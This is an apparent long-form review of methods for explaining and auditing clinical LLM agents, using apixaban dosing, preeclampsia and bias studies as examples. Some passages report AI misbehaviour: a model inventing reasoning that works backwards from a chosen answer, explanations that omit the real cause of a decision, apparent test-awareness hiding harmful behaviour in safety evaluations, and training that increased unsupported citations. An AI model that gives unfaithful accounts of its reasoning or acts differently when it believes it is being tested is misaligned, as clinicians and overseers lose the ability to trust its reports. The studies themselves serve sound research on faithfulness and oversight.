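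Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the agent on a version of the chart for every combination of findings, so the number of versions doubles with each added finding. Three findings need eight versions, but 20 need more than a million, which would take about three years at a minute and a half per run. Software such as SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. The scores also depend on what replaces a removed finding. If the evaluator replaces an age of 82 with 81, age will appear irrelevant.

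An attribution score for an agent's final dose recommendation can also miss an earlier decision that mattered, such as not opening the medication list. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that scores for a single step are informative only alongside the tools the agent could have used, the information it had at that point, and a way to combine the steps into an account of the run.

### Four ways of looking inside a model

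Each layer of an LLM computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers use four main methods to relate these activations to the model's output, but only some of the methods test whether the activations affect the output.

| Method | What the researcher does | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict a property from the activations | The information is present (correlation) |
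| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to rewrite the activations as a small number of active features | Which features accompany which text (correlation), unless the researcher also changes a feature |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with its value from another input | Whether that activation affects the output (intervention) |
| Attribution graph | Traces influence between features in a more readable copy of the model | A hypothesis about causes, which needs an intervention in the original model |

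A probe might detect "creatinine above 1.5" almost perfectly in the agent that copies the old order. The model has read the result, but the result has no effect on the dose.

Single neurons respond to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Sparse autoencoders address this by converting an activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructing h as approximately Wz + b. Each entry is a feature, which a researcher or another language model names after looking at the texts that activate it most. The researcher can also raise a feature or set it to zero, reconstruct the activation and let the model continue, to test whether the feature affects the output or is only correlated with it.

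To use activation patching, an evaluator could take a patient aged 82 who weighs 70 kg, so that the dose depends on creatinine. She runs the model once with a creatinine of 1.6 and once with 1.0, then repeats the first run with the activation at the creatinine token copied from the second. If the probability of "2.5" falls, that activation carried information the dose depended on. If nothing changes, the model may have a second route to the same answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such arrangements as OR gates. They resemble redundant findings in a chart, where either finding alone would support the recommendation.

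### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model. Besides attention layers, a Transformer has layers that process each token position separately. The researchers train a set of features to reproduce the output of those layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. They then run a prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values, and choose one output token to explain. With attention fixed, a feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input.

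Graphs of these influences can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, with about a hundred features active at each token. Pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of 10 and reduces the explained share of behavior by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then label the features by hand and group similar ones.

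Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the replacement model reproduces the original. For a small 18-layer model, their largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts excluded easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. For a particular prompt, they add error terms that make the outputs match exactly. However, nobody can interpret those terms, and two models with the same output may compute it differently.

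Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from the creatinine result to the place where the model writes the dose, but not why the model attended to the creatinine. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns through the features that produce them.

### A diagnosis the prompt never named

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and its most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia,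 a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure.

Although the prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia", the graph included features that are active in text about preeclampsia, some of them most strongly on the word itself. The features for pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure. The pain, headache and liver results contributed less. The preeclampsia features activated features for visual problems and proteinuria. The model also activated features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause similar pain.

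To test whether the preeclampsia features affected the answer, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is better evidence than if the answer had only become worse, because the model switched to the other diagnosis it had already represented. The change in the answer is also stronger evidence than the changes in the internal features, because the inhibition method guarantees some of the agreement between those changes and the graph.

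The evidence would be stronger with a second intervention that replaced the features instead of inhibiting them. In a simpler example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became "Sacramento". For the medical case, they report only inhibition. Inhibiting a feature in these experiments can mean holding it at a negative multiple of its normal value, which may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. Some other interventions in the paper had an interesting effect only when they were much stronger than the features' natural activations, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

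The researchers acknowledge that the medical example is one brief case with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis, and that the diagram shows only part of what the model computed. They warn that the example is not a reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the paper presents those successes.

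Results for three other medical prompts were less clear. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model's output was a question about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain supported that output, but so did features for meningitis, which was not particularly likely. For a student with fever and a stiff neck, meningitis features led to a question about a rash. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the output was a question about chest pain. His symptoms activated the features for heart failure but contributed only weakly to those for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks.

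### Comparing the graph with the written reasons

After suggesting visual disturbances, the model wrote that the presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia. The inhibition experiment supports this rationale, even though the model wrote it after giving its answer. However, the quoted rationale does not mention that pregnancy contributed far more than the liver results.

In the chest pain case, the model's written rationale was that the answer would change the diagnostic approach and its urgency. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the likelihood of chest pain under the two diagnoses, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced it. An expert with full access to the model therefore couldn't confirm or refute a fairly ordinary clinical rationale. In another example, from outside medicine, the graph contradicted the written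 reasoning by showing that the model had started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it.

### Locating and changing a patient's sex

Researchers have used internal methods more systematically to study sex and race, because they can define these signals in advance. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for these signals in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. They first asked it to write short case descriptions, or vignettes, for particular diseases. In these vignettes, 98% of patients with sarcoidosis and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis were female, compared with about 64% and 76% of real patients in American studies.

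The researchers then took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and patched it into the name of the disease, one layer at a time. They measured the effect with a rewrite score:

score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability that the model writes "Male". The effect was concentrated in layer 18, near the middle of the network. Patching at the original strength did not change the patients' sex, but at double strength or more, every vignette described a man. The text remained about as fluent as before.

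Race was harder to locate. The relevant activations were spread over early and middle layers, and patching one layer changed the patient's race less reliably than it had changed sex. Patching several neighboring layers together worked better. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of several LLMs, also found that information about race and ethnicity is distributed, and that the emphasis on facets such as geography or language varies by model.

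Ahsan and colleagues next tested whether the signals affected a clinical judgment. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and removed the words that revealed their sex. They then patched in the "male" or "female" signal and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female signal than with the male one. In a similar test of race, it answered yes 8.25 points more often with the Black signal than with the white one, although this difference varied considerably with the wording of the question.

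When the prompt stated the patient's demographics, the differences were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race. The larger effect of the race patch may be partly artificial, because the researchers doubled the strength of the signal. They also sampled 500 lists of possible diagnoses and found significant differences in where the model ranked the correct diagnosis, but they used only one case for sex and one for race.

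### A race feature and the reasons the model gave

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They trained a probe to predict from the autoencoders' features whether a discharge summary belonged to a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

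That is only a correlation, so the researchers raised the feature and asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

These figures probably exaggerate how much race normally matters. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced in a separate set of notes. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so raising it may suggest violence to the model directly as well as changing the patient's race. The claim that they manipulated only race is therefore too strong.

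The comparison with the written reasons is more convincing. The prompt made the model state the patient's race first, and after the intervention it usually named the race the researchers had introduced. Yet none of the reasoning contained words such as "Black" or "racial". In one example, the smaller model first answered that nothing in the note suggested a risk. When the researchers raised the feature, it answered yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. The note was the same both times, so those findings cannot explain why the answer changed. The explanation left out the cause of the change, whatever mixture of race and violence the feature represents.

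Ahsan and Wallace then tried to use the features to reduce bias. In vignettes about cocaine abuse, setting the race feature to zero cut the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. The method did much worse when the models judged real hospital notes or scenarios about pain relief. The table gives the paper's average differences as odds and shows how much the model's preference for "yes" or "no" fell when the researchers zeroed all the race features they had found.

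| Question | Model | Odds of "yes" for a Black patient compared with a white one (calculated) | Fall in the preference after removing race features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 16% higher | 0.8% |
| Risk of gestational hypertension | 2B | 20% higher | 1.1% |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 67% higher | 2.9% |
| Offer pain medication | 2B | 19% higher | 0.01% |
| Offer pain medication | 9B | 18% lower | 0.3% |

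All five racial differences were statistically significant. Removing the features slightly reduced the difference for fibroids and gestational hypertension and had no effect on the other three. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tasks, though it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. If so, race could influence a recommendation even when an auditor finds no active race feature, because a feature labeled as a clinical concept might carry the same information. Swapping the patient's stated race and rerunning the model would show whether the recommendation changes, but not which features are responsible.

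### Which representations a model can put into words

An explanation can omit an influence because the model doesn't report it, or because the influence is in a form the model can't readily report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a way to tell these apart. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an activation would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions and a thousand prompts:

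J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t), for t′ at or after t

scores for words = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here h is the activation and W is the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. The averaging matters because a calculation on one prompt would confuse what the model can generally express with what it happens to write in that context.

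Gurnee and colleagues call the representations built from a few of these word-related directions the J-space. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did worse on more complex internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space.

This suggests that two agents choosing an apixaban dose could differ in a way that neither trace would reveal. An agent that works out internally that the patient meets two criteria may use representations it could put into words. One that recalls "2.5 mg" as a familiar fact about elderly patients may have little to report, but would still produce a fluent paragraph if asked for its reasons. This is an inference from general findings, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test it with drug doses.

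A model may also leave out of its answer something it represents and could put into words. In one example, the lens showed the model identifying suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in text the model reads. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out previously hidden harmful behavior. Hospitals usually test agents on invented patients, so an agent that represents a test chart as fictional might behave differently with a real one.

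In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. This probably excludes many drug names and diagnoses, though the researchers describe extensions to longer terms. Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

### From one token to a whole run

An attribution graph explains one output token, but an agent may produce thousands in a run. If the agent has already written "two criteria are met, so the dose is 2.5 mg" in its trace, a graph for the dose in the final recommendation may show little more than copying from that sentence. The evaluator would then need another graph for that sentence, and others for the earlier steps that determined which results the agent retrieved. Chaduvula and colleagues note that research on internal mechanisms still concentrates on single steps.

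Newer methods reduce the work for each graph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that traces a circuit from a single pass through the model, with no replacement model and no patching. The technique still explains a particular prompt, so someone has to decide which of the many steps in an agent's run to examine.

Lack of access is a harder obstacle for most buyers. The free tool *circuit-tracer* can build attribution graphs and run interventions, but only for models that have available weights and already trained replacement features. A hospital that rents a proprietary model has neither, and often the vendor of the clinical agent doesn't either, because it rents the model from someone else. Studying a similar open model is a poor substitute because models may differ internally. Ahsan and Wallace, for example, caution that other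 models may encode race differently from Gemma 2.

Feature labels need checking against clinical text. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that a public database described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In discharge summaries, it was active on mentions of heart valve replacements and tube changes. Another feature, labeled as being about highways, was active on "bypass" in the surgical sense. They had another language model write new labels from clinical examples, which helped, but a label still summarizes when a feature is active and can be wrong.

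A vendor with full access to a model could truthfully report that it had looked inside and found no sign of bias. Lindsey and colleagues think such a result from their current methods would be only modest evidence of safety, because the methods could easily have missed a problem.

### Whether the internals are the real explanation

The model's internal computation produces the dose, and its written reasons can differ from that computation, as the belligerence experiment showed. A controlled experiment on the chart identifies real causes of the dose, whether or not anyone knows which layer carries the information. Internal methods can then show how those causes produce the dose.

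Readable descriptions of a model's internal mechanisms have to leave out most of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that faithfully describing the mechanisms behind even simple answers seems to require an overwhelmingly large graph. Somebody has to choose which parts of that graph to show and what to call them.

Even a correct and readable explanation of the model's internals may not help the doctor. Suppose researchers show that a feature for old age raises the probability of "2.5" and that suppressing it changes the dose to 5 mg, while the features for weight and creatinine have no effect. The developer learns from this causal evidence that the agent uses only one of the three criteria, but the doctor still has to check the dose against the chart and the label.

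## Designing agents whose recommendations depend on the explanation

A developer who finds that an agent uses only one of the label's three criteria can retrain the agent and repeat the tests, or move the dose calculation out of the model and into ordinary code. If the code computes the dose from the patient's age, weight and creatinine, nobody has to test whether those values affected the dose, because the code has no other inputs.

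The code can be a rule from a guideline, a simple classifier that receives only named findings, or a procedure that selects among written arguments. In each case, one step of the run is faithful by construction, but a model still supplies that step's input.

### One rule and three values

For the apixaban patient, the LLM reads the chart and returns three values, each with its date and the text it came from: age 82, weight 58 kg and creatinine 1.6 mg/dL. Code then applies the label:

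criteria met = (age ≥ 80) + (weight ≤ 60 kg) + (creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

dose = 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two criteria are met, otherwise 5 mg

The screen can show this calculation as the explanation. The calculation also gives the exact dose for any altered chart, without a replay. A real version would need more inputs, since the code must stop if the patient takes apixaban for a clot, has valvular disease or takes ketoconazole.

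The Arden Syntax, a language for writing clinical rules as code, dates from the 1990s. Such rules run on structured data, which an LLM can extract from free-text notes.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) tests this division of labor in a system called MedDEx. An LLM converts the record into values from fixed lists, code follows the guideline's decision graph to the permitted treatments, and the LLM writes the plan. On MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases and 440 guideline trees, MedDEx with the small model Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference conclusion in 96.3% of cases. The best method that relied on the same model to follow the guideline agreed in 83.7%.

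To isolate the rule step, the researchers gave code and a model the same patient data and disease stage for lung cancer cases and had each choose among nine treatment scenarios. The table shows how often the choice matched the clinicians' plan exactly and how often it matched only the plan's broad group.

| What chose the scenario | Exact match | Same broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
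| Model with the guideline's rules added | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Model with rules and a chain of thought | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Code | 79.9% | 94.2% |

With a chain of thought, the model found the right group as often as the code did, but it often picked the wrong scenario within it. A doctor could easily miss that kind of error in a fluent trace. Because the code follows its rules exactly, the 20% of cases where it didn't match the clinicians' plans could come from wrong inputs, mistakes in the rules, clinicians who departed from the guideline, or the keyword search that Lu and colleagues used to classify those plans.

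The models in these experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might follow the rules just as well.

### When a value is missing

*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared a rule-based system with Claude Opus 5.5 on six clinical scores and formulas. In the rule-based system, a smaller, weaker LLM marked each input as present, absent or unknown. Code then worked out which results were still possible and prompted the clinician only for inputs that could change the risk category.

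The same method works for apixaban when the creatinine is missing.

| Age | Weight | Possible doses | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 58 kg | 2.5 mg | Recommend 2.5 mg, since two criteria are already met |
| 82 | 70 kg | 2.5 or 5 mg | Ask for the creatinine |
| 70 | 70 kg | 5 mg | Recommend 5 mg, since at most one criterion can be met |

A program that treated missing values as normal would give 5 mg in the second case without requesting the missing value. The doctor may also want a creatinine measurement in the other two cases, but doesn't need it to choose between these doses.

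On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, with a simulated clinician answering the questions, the rule-based version assigned the correct category in 99.4%. Treating missing values as normal lowered this to 91.2% and placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The Opus agent was right in 99.6% of cases, so accuracy was no reason to prefer the rule-based version, although 9.5% of the agent's questions could not have changed the result. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong or vague answers, accuracy fell to 83.5% for the agent and 87.0% for the rule-based version, and the agent answered too early in 2.7% of cases, which the rule-based version never did.

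### What the rule does not explain

The calculation shows why these three values give 2.5 mg, but not why the model extracted them. In the MedDEx lung cancer cases, the system got all three parts of the cancer stage right only 18% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and language. In the other cases, an explanation that cited the extracted stage would have been faithful to how the system reached its recommendation, but the stage would have been wrong.

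A doctor cannot infer from a suitable plan that the stage is right. When Lu and colleagues removed the code that computed the stage, staging accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points, but agreement on the final plan fell by only 1.3 points.

Information outside the rule can also influence the result through the extraction step. Suppose an 82-year-old patient has a creatinine of 1.2 and weighed 58 kg last week and 64 kg two years ago. The chart also contains an old order for 5 mg. With the current weight, the patient meets two criteria and needs 2.5 mg. If the old order leads the model to extract 64 kg instead, the code will give 5 mg. The order has then affected the dose, although it appears nowhere in the calculation.

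Vera Zúñiga's software rejects any value whose supporting quotation does not appear word for word in the note. This check rejects invented values, but both weights here are genuine, so it would accept either. A better safeguard is to have the model return every weight with its date, so that code can choose the latest. Where the hospital's system stores age, weight and creatinine as structured data, code can read them directly without the model.

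To test for this kind of leak, an evaluator deletes the old order, reruns the extraction and compares the weights. Comparing weights catches more errors than comparing doses. If the creatinine were 1.6, incorrectly extracting a weight of 64 kg would leave the dose at 2.5 mg, so only the weight comparison would show the error.

The choice of dosing rule needs the same scrutiny, because the model makes that choice when it decides whether the patient has atrial fibrillation or a clot in the leg. If the model has to extract the reason for treatment as a fact, with a quotation, a doctor can at least see that decision.

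The model may also have some freedom after the rule has run. In MedDEx, it receives the whole record again when it writes the plan, and it chooses among the treatments when the guideline permits several. On MedGUIDE, a benchmark where several options often remained, MedDEx beat the next-best method by less than half a percentage point. A dosing agent can remove this freedom by printing the computed dose from a template.

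### Predicting from named findings

A concept bottleneck model must base its prediction on scores for named findings, called concepts, such as shadowing on a chest X-ray. No label specifies how much shadowing should raise the predicted probability of pneumonia, so the model learns that weight from data.

CBM-RAG is the main example among clinical agents. As Alam, Srivastav and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG*, describe it, the classifier works in four steps:

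1. GPT-4 lists 20 concepts for each class: COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal.
2. One model converts the X-ray into embeddings, and another does the same for the name of each concept.
3. Software scores each concept from 0 to 1 by its closest match anywhere in the image.
4. A single layer of weights converts the concept scores into a score for each class.

A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight. If consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) scores 0.8 and has a weight of 1.5 for pneumonia, it adds 1.2 to the pneumonia score. These contributions are the actual terms of the calculation, unlike the estimates from SHAP.

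On a dataset of 33,920 X-rays, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 72% and 78% for two earlier concept bottleneck models and 78% for Bio-ViL, a model without a bottleneck. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the concepts with the largest contributions, and rose when they corrected three or four concepts in misclassified images. The final layer receives only the concept scores, so the fall was to be expected, though the researchers take it as validation that the model predicts from its concepts.

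A score labeled "consolidation" may not measure consolidation. The embeddings for images and concept names come from separate models, and neither CBM-RAG paper reports checking the scores against radiologists' findings. The score could also partly reflect something else, such as whether the scanner was portable, which would help the classifier if portable scanners are used mostly for very sick patients.

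*AdaCBM* (2024) compared concepts labeled by doctors with concepts generated by GPT-4 and got almost the same results: 83.1 and 82.8 on one image dataset, 74.3 and 74.1 on another. High accuracy is therefore not enough to choose between them. Expert labels are also scarce. According to *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), XpertXAI addresses this by extracting concepts from existing radiology reports, using phrases that radiologists defined.

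The bottleneck covers only the classification. Five LLM agents then look up documents and write the report, and the text can differ from the scores. Language models graded the reports at 84% to 90% on average by comparing them with reference reports that another model had written. These grades provide little evidence about whether the reports are faithful.

The most useful feature for a clinician in the later demonstration, *CBM-RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025), is a screen that lists the concepts by contribution and lets the user change a score and see the prediction update. A radiologist who sees no consolidation can set that score to zero and see immediately whether the diagnosis depended on it. The developers had not yet run formal usability studies.

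### Choosing among written arguments

Some treatment decisions cannot be settled by a fixed rule or a list of findings. For these, *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) has an LLM write arguments and a symbolic program select among them. A generator agent proposes a treatment by arguing, in a fixed form, that given certain facts about the patient and a goal, the treatment promotes that goal. A verifier agent then asks set questions, such as whether the treatment has side effects or alternatives. If the proposal fails a question, the generator writes a new argument that attacks the proposal. The program then keeps each argument that has no attackers or whose attackers are themselves attacked.

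In one example, an 18-year-old woman with migraines and essential tremor needs a drug to prevent the migraines. The agents propose valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. Two further arguments attack valproic acid, because of its side effects and because it could worsen her tremor. The program rejects it and accepts either of the others. Propranolol also treats essential tremor, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the program uses only information about which arguments attack which, so it doesn't choose between the two.

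ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4 answered 83.3% of 300 MedQA questions correctly, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary chain of thought. On 300 questions from PubMedQA, which contains research questions about abstracts, the figures were 81.6% and 77.2%. The models tested are old. Sim and Chen also object, in *Critique of impure reason*, that questions with restricted answers do not resemble real cases.

To measure explainability, Hong and colleagues trained another LLM to predict each decision from the recorded reasoning. It was correct on 91 of 100 questions with ArgMed-Agents, 73 with a chain of thought and 95 with an older rule-based system. The recorded reasoning therefore usually indicates the decision, but the model may have produced its arguments for reasons other than the ones they state.

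Unlisted information can enter when the model writes the attacks. A model that already favors verapamil, perhaps because of a remark in the chart, could write attacks on the other two drugs and none on verapamil. The program would then select verapamil by applying its rules correctly to a biased set of arguments. A single false claim about a side effect could skew the selection in the same way, because treatments cannot attack claims about the evidence.

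Hong and colleagues suggest that the system can detect its own errors, because having no surviving treatment indicates faulty reasoning. They found identifiable errors in 63% of such cases, so more than a third of the warnings had no identified error. The figure leaves out cases where a wrong treatment survived. Collaco and colleagues describe both ArgMed-Agents and CBM-RAG as proofs of concept.

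### Changing the examples and the prompt

A hospital that can't redesign its agent can still change the instructions. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested whether doing so makes explanations more faithful. They changed or removed one concept, such as a symptom or the patient's sex, at a time in each question and recorded how much the answer shifted over 25 samples. They then correlated those effects with the importance each explanation gave to the concepts. A score of 1 means the explanation gives the most importance to the concepts that most affect the answer, and 0 means no relationship.

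The table gives the scores on 20 MedQA questions.

| Setting | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 0.169 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| Three examples | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.143 |
| Ten examples | 0.206 | 0.153 | 0.282 |
| Answer first, explanation afterwards | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.418 |
| Reasoning first, then the answer | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.201 |
| Key concepts hidden until the model asks for them | 0.175 | 0.120 | 0.253 |
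| No examples, version without instruction tuning | not tested | 0.084 | 0.019 |

The paper reports that examples significantly affect faithfulness and that prompting has a strong influence. The data are too limited to support either conclusion. Of the 18 scores in the first six rows, 16 have 90% intervals that include zero. Adding three examples raised the score for one model and lowered it for the other two, and asking for the answer first produced both the lowest and the highest scores.

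Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, gave the most consistent result. The score rose from 0.084 to 0.217 for the larger Llama model and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the smaller one. The intervals again overlap heavily, and McMillan and colleagues caution that the tuned models may simply follow the test's instructions better.

On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, scores were higher, between 0.254 and 0.692. GPT-4.1-mini's score changed the most, falling from 0.613 with no examples to 0.254 when it wrote its reasoning before the answer, but even those two scores have overlapping intervals.

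The low MedQA scores may also be an artifact of redundant clues, which distort ablation scores on exam questions. A hospital can try different prompts, but it should test them on its own cases and also check accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 92% to 79% when it had to answer before explaining.

### Training a model to give supported reasons

Developers who control the model can reward faithful reasoning during training. The results depend a great deal on what the reward counts as faithful.

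Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources and cite them. They first rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose by 5 points over the starting model, but the share of claims without a citation that supported them rose too, from 16.5% to 31.8%. They then changed the reward to

R = r(correct) × gate + λ₂ r(relevant searches) + λ₃ r(support) + λ₄ r(conciseness)

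A separate model checks whether each claim has a citation that supports it. The gate is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer with one unsupported claim earns no credit for being correct. The conciseness term penalizes searching too often, so the agent can't simply pile up citations.

With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy stayed at 75%. The measure of unsupported claims is close to the one used in training, although GPT-5.5 judged the claims instead of the training model. Scores also improved on measures less similar to the reward. The score for covering the evidence that physicians had listed for each question rose from 58.7 to 82.6, and a safety score on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical advice, rose by 13.2 points.

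All of this concerns whether the citations support the answer. The reward does not penalize the model for adding citations to an answer it already had, so it does not ensure that the answer depends on them.

The evidence for two other methods is weaker. For one of them, *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade each reasoning step against a checklist drawn from evidence-based medicine, for example on whether the step applies the retrieved evidence to the patient. Training on those grades raised checklist scores by 15.5% on average, but the model was trained on that kind of measure. Accuracy on three benchmarks kept out of training was higher than with training that rewarded only correct answers in five of six comparisons, and lower in the other.

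*Clinical-R1* (2025) reports explanations that cite more of the patient's findings and reject more alternative diagnoses. Its training penalized conclusions that did not refer back to established statements, which is close to rewarding more frequent citation, and a model can learn to cite findings more often without depending on them more.

### Coverage, accuracy and upkeep

Code can apply a recommendation only if someone can write it as a rule. *MedGuideX* (2026) converts guidelines into decision trees and then into Python functions, and it discards recommendations that do not describe a concrete action or do not fit the form "if this condition, then this action". It would probably discard advice to weigh a patient's preferences.

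Missing data limits coverage further. Vera Zúñiga found that the documented facts determined the score's category in only 52% of 584 published case reports. For HEART, a chest pain score, the figure was 13%. An agent that does not guess will often have to ask for the missing facts, and busy clinicians may not answer.

Concept bottlenecks can reduce accuracy because the classifier can't use anything in the image that its concepts don't describe. *AdaCBM* treats this loss as a known problem and tries to reduce it. If the loss is large, London's objection to requiring explanations applies.

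Rules written in code also need maintenance. For MedDEx, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code, and the researchers audited it, tested it on examples from the guidelines and reviewed it by hand before freezing it. A hospital would have to repeat that work whenever a guideline changed. When the FDA revises the apixaban label, an agent that actually follows the retrieved text will change its advice the same day, while the code will keep applying the old thresholds until someone updates it.

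Writing "less than 60 kg" instead of "60 kg or less" in the code changes the dose for some patients who weigh exactly 60 kg, so tests should include values on each threshold. A standard formula can also have several versions. Vera Zúñiga's code for estimating kidney function matched only 51% of a benchmark's labels, because the benchmark sometimes used ideal or adjusted body weight instead of actual weight. The explanation should state which version the code uses.

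### Matching the design to the decision

| Decision | Suitable design | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban dose or a risk score | Extracted facts and a coded rule | Whether irrelevant parts of the chart affect the extracted values |
| Sorting X-rays into a few known classes | Concept bottleneck | Whether each score measures the finding it names |
| Restarting apixaban after a bleed in the brain | Written arguments, with the doctor choosing | False or missing arguments |
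| Ranking the causes of a headache | Ordinary LLM agent | Stated reasons, planted cues and citations |

When a drug's label specifies the dose, coded rules are the best choice even if a frontier model is just as accurate, because a reviewer can read the rule and check three values. The case for the other two designs is weaker. A concept bottleneck is worth having only after radiologists have checked its scores, and the argument program is better at organizing a disagreement than at resolving it.

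One agent can combine several designs. It might set out the arguments for and against restarting apixaban, leave that decision to the doctor, and then calculate the dose in code. The screen should mark which statements come from the calculation and which the model wrote, since both will be worded confidently.

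## Measuring what explanations do to clinicians' decisions

At the bedside, an explanation can help a patient only by changing what the doctor orders, and it can also make those orders worse. Labeling which statements on a screen come from code and which from a model is therefore useful only if doctors treat the two kinds differently. Traces, citations and heat maps are also useful only if they change what doctors do.

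### Trust and appropriate reliance

Suppose an agent recommends the right apixaban dose for 90 of 100 patients. If a fluent explanation persuades doctors to accept every recommendation, their trust has risen, but ten patients get the wrong dose. The hospital wants appropriate reliance, which means doctors follow the advice for the 90 and override it for the ten. A survey of doctors' trust in the agent can't distinguish these two outcomes.

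Trust can also rise without good reason. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which non-experts trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need the doctor's answer both before and after she sees the advice.

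| Doctor's first dose | Agent's dose | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep her dose |
| Wrong | Right | Switch to the agent's dose |
| Right | Wrong | Keep her dose |
| Wrong | Wrong | Look again, since neither dose is right |

The second and third rows show whether she can tell good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues calculate a rate for each, using a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

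adoption of correct advice = (switched to the agent's right answer) / (first answer wrong, agent right)

resistance to incorrect advice = (kept her own right answer) / (first answer right, agent wrong)

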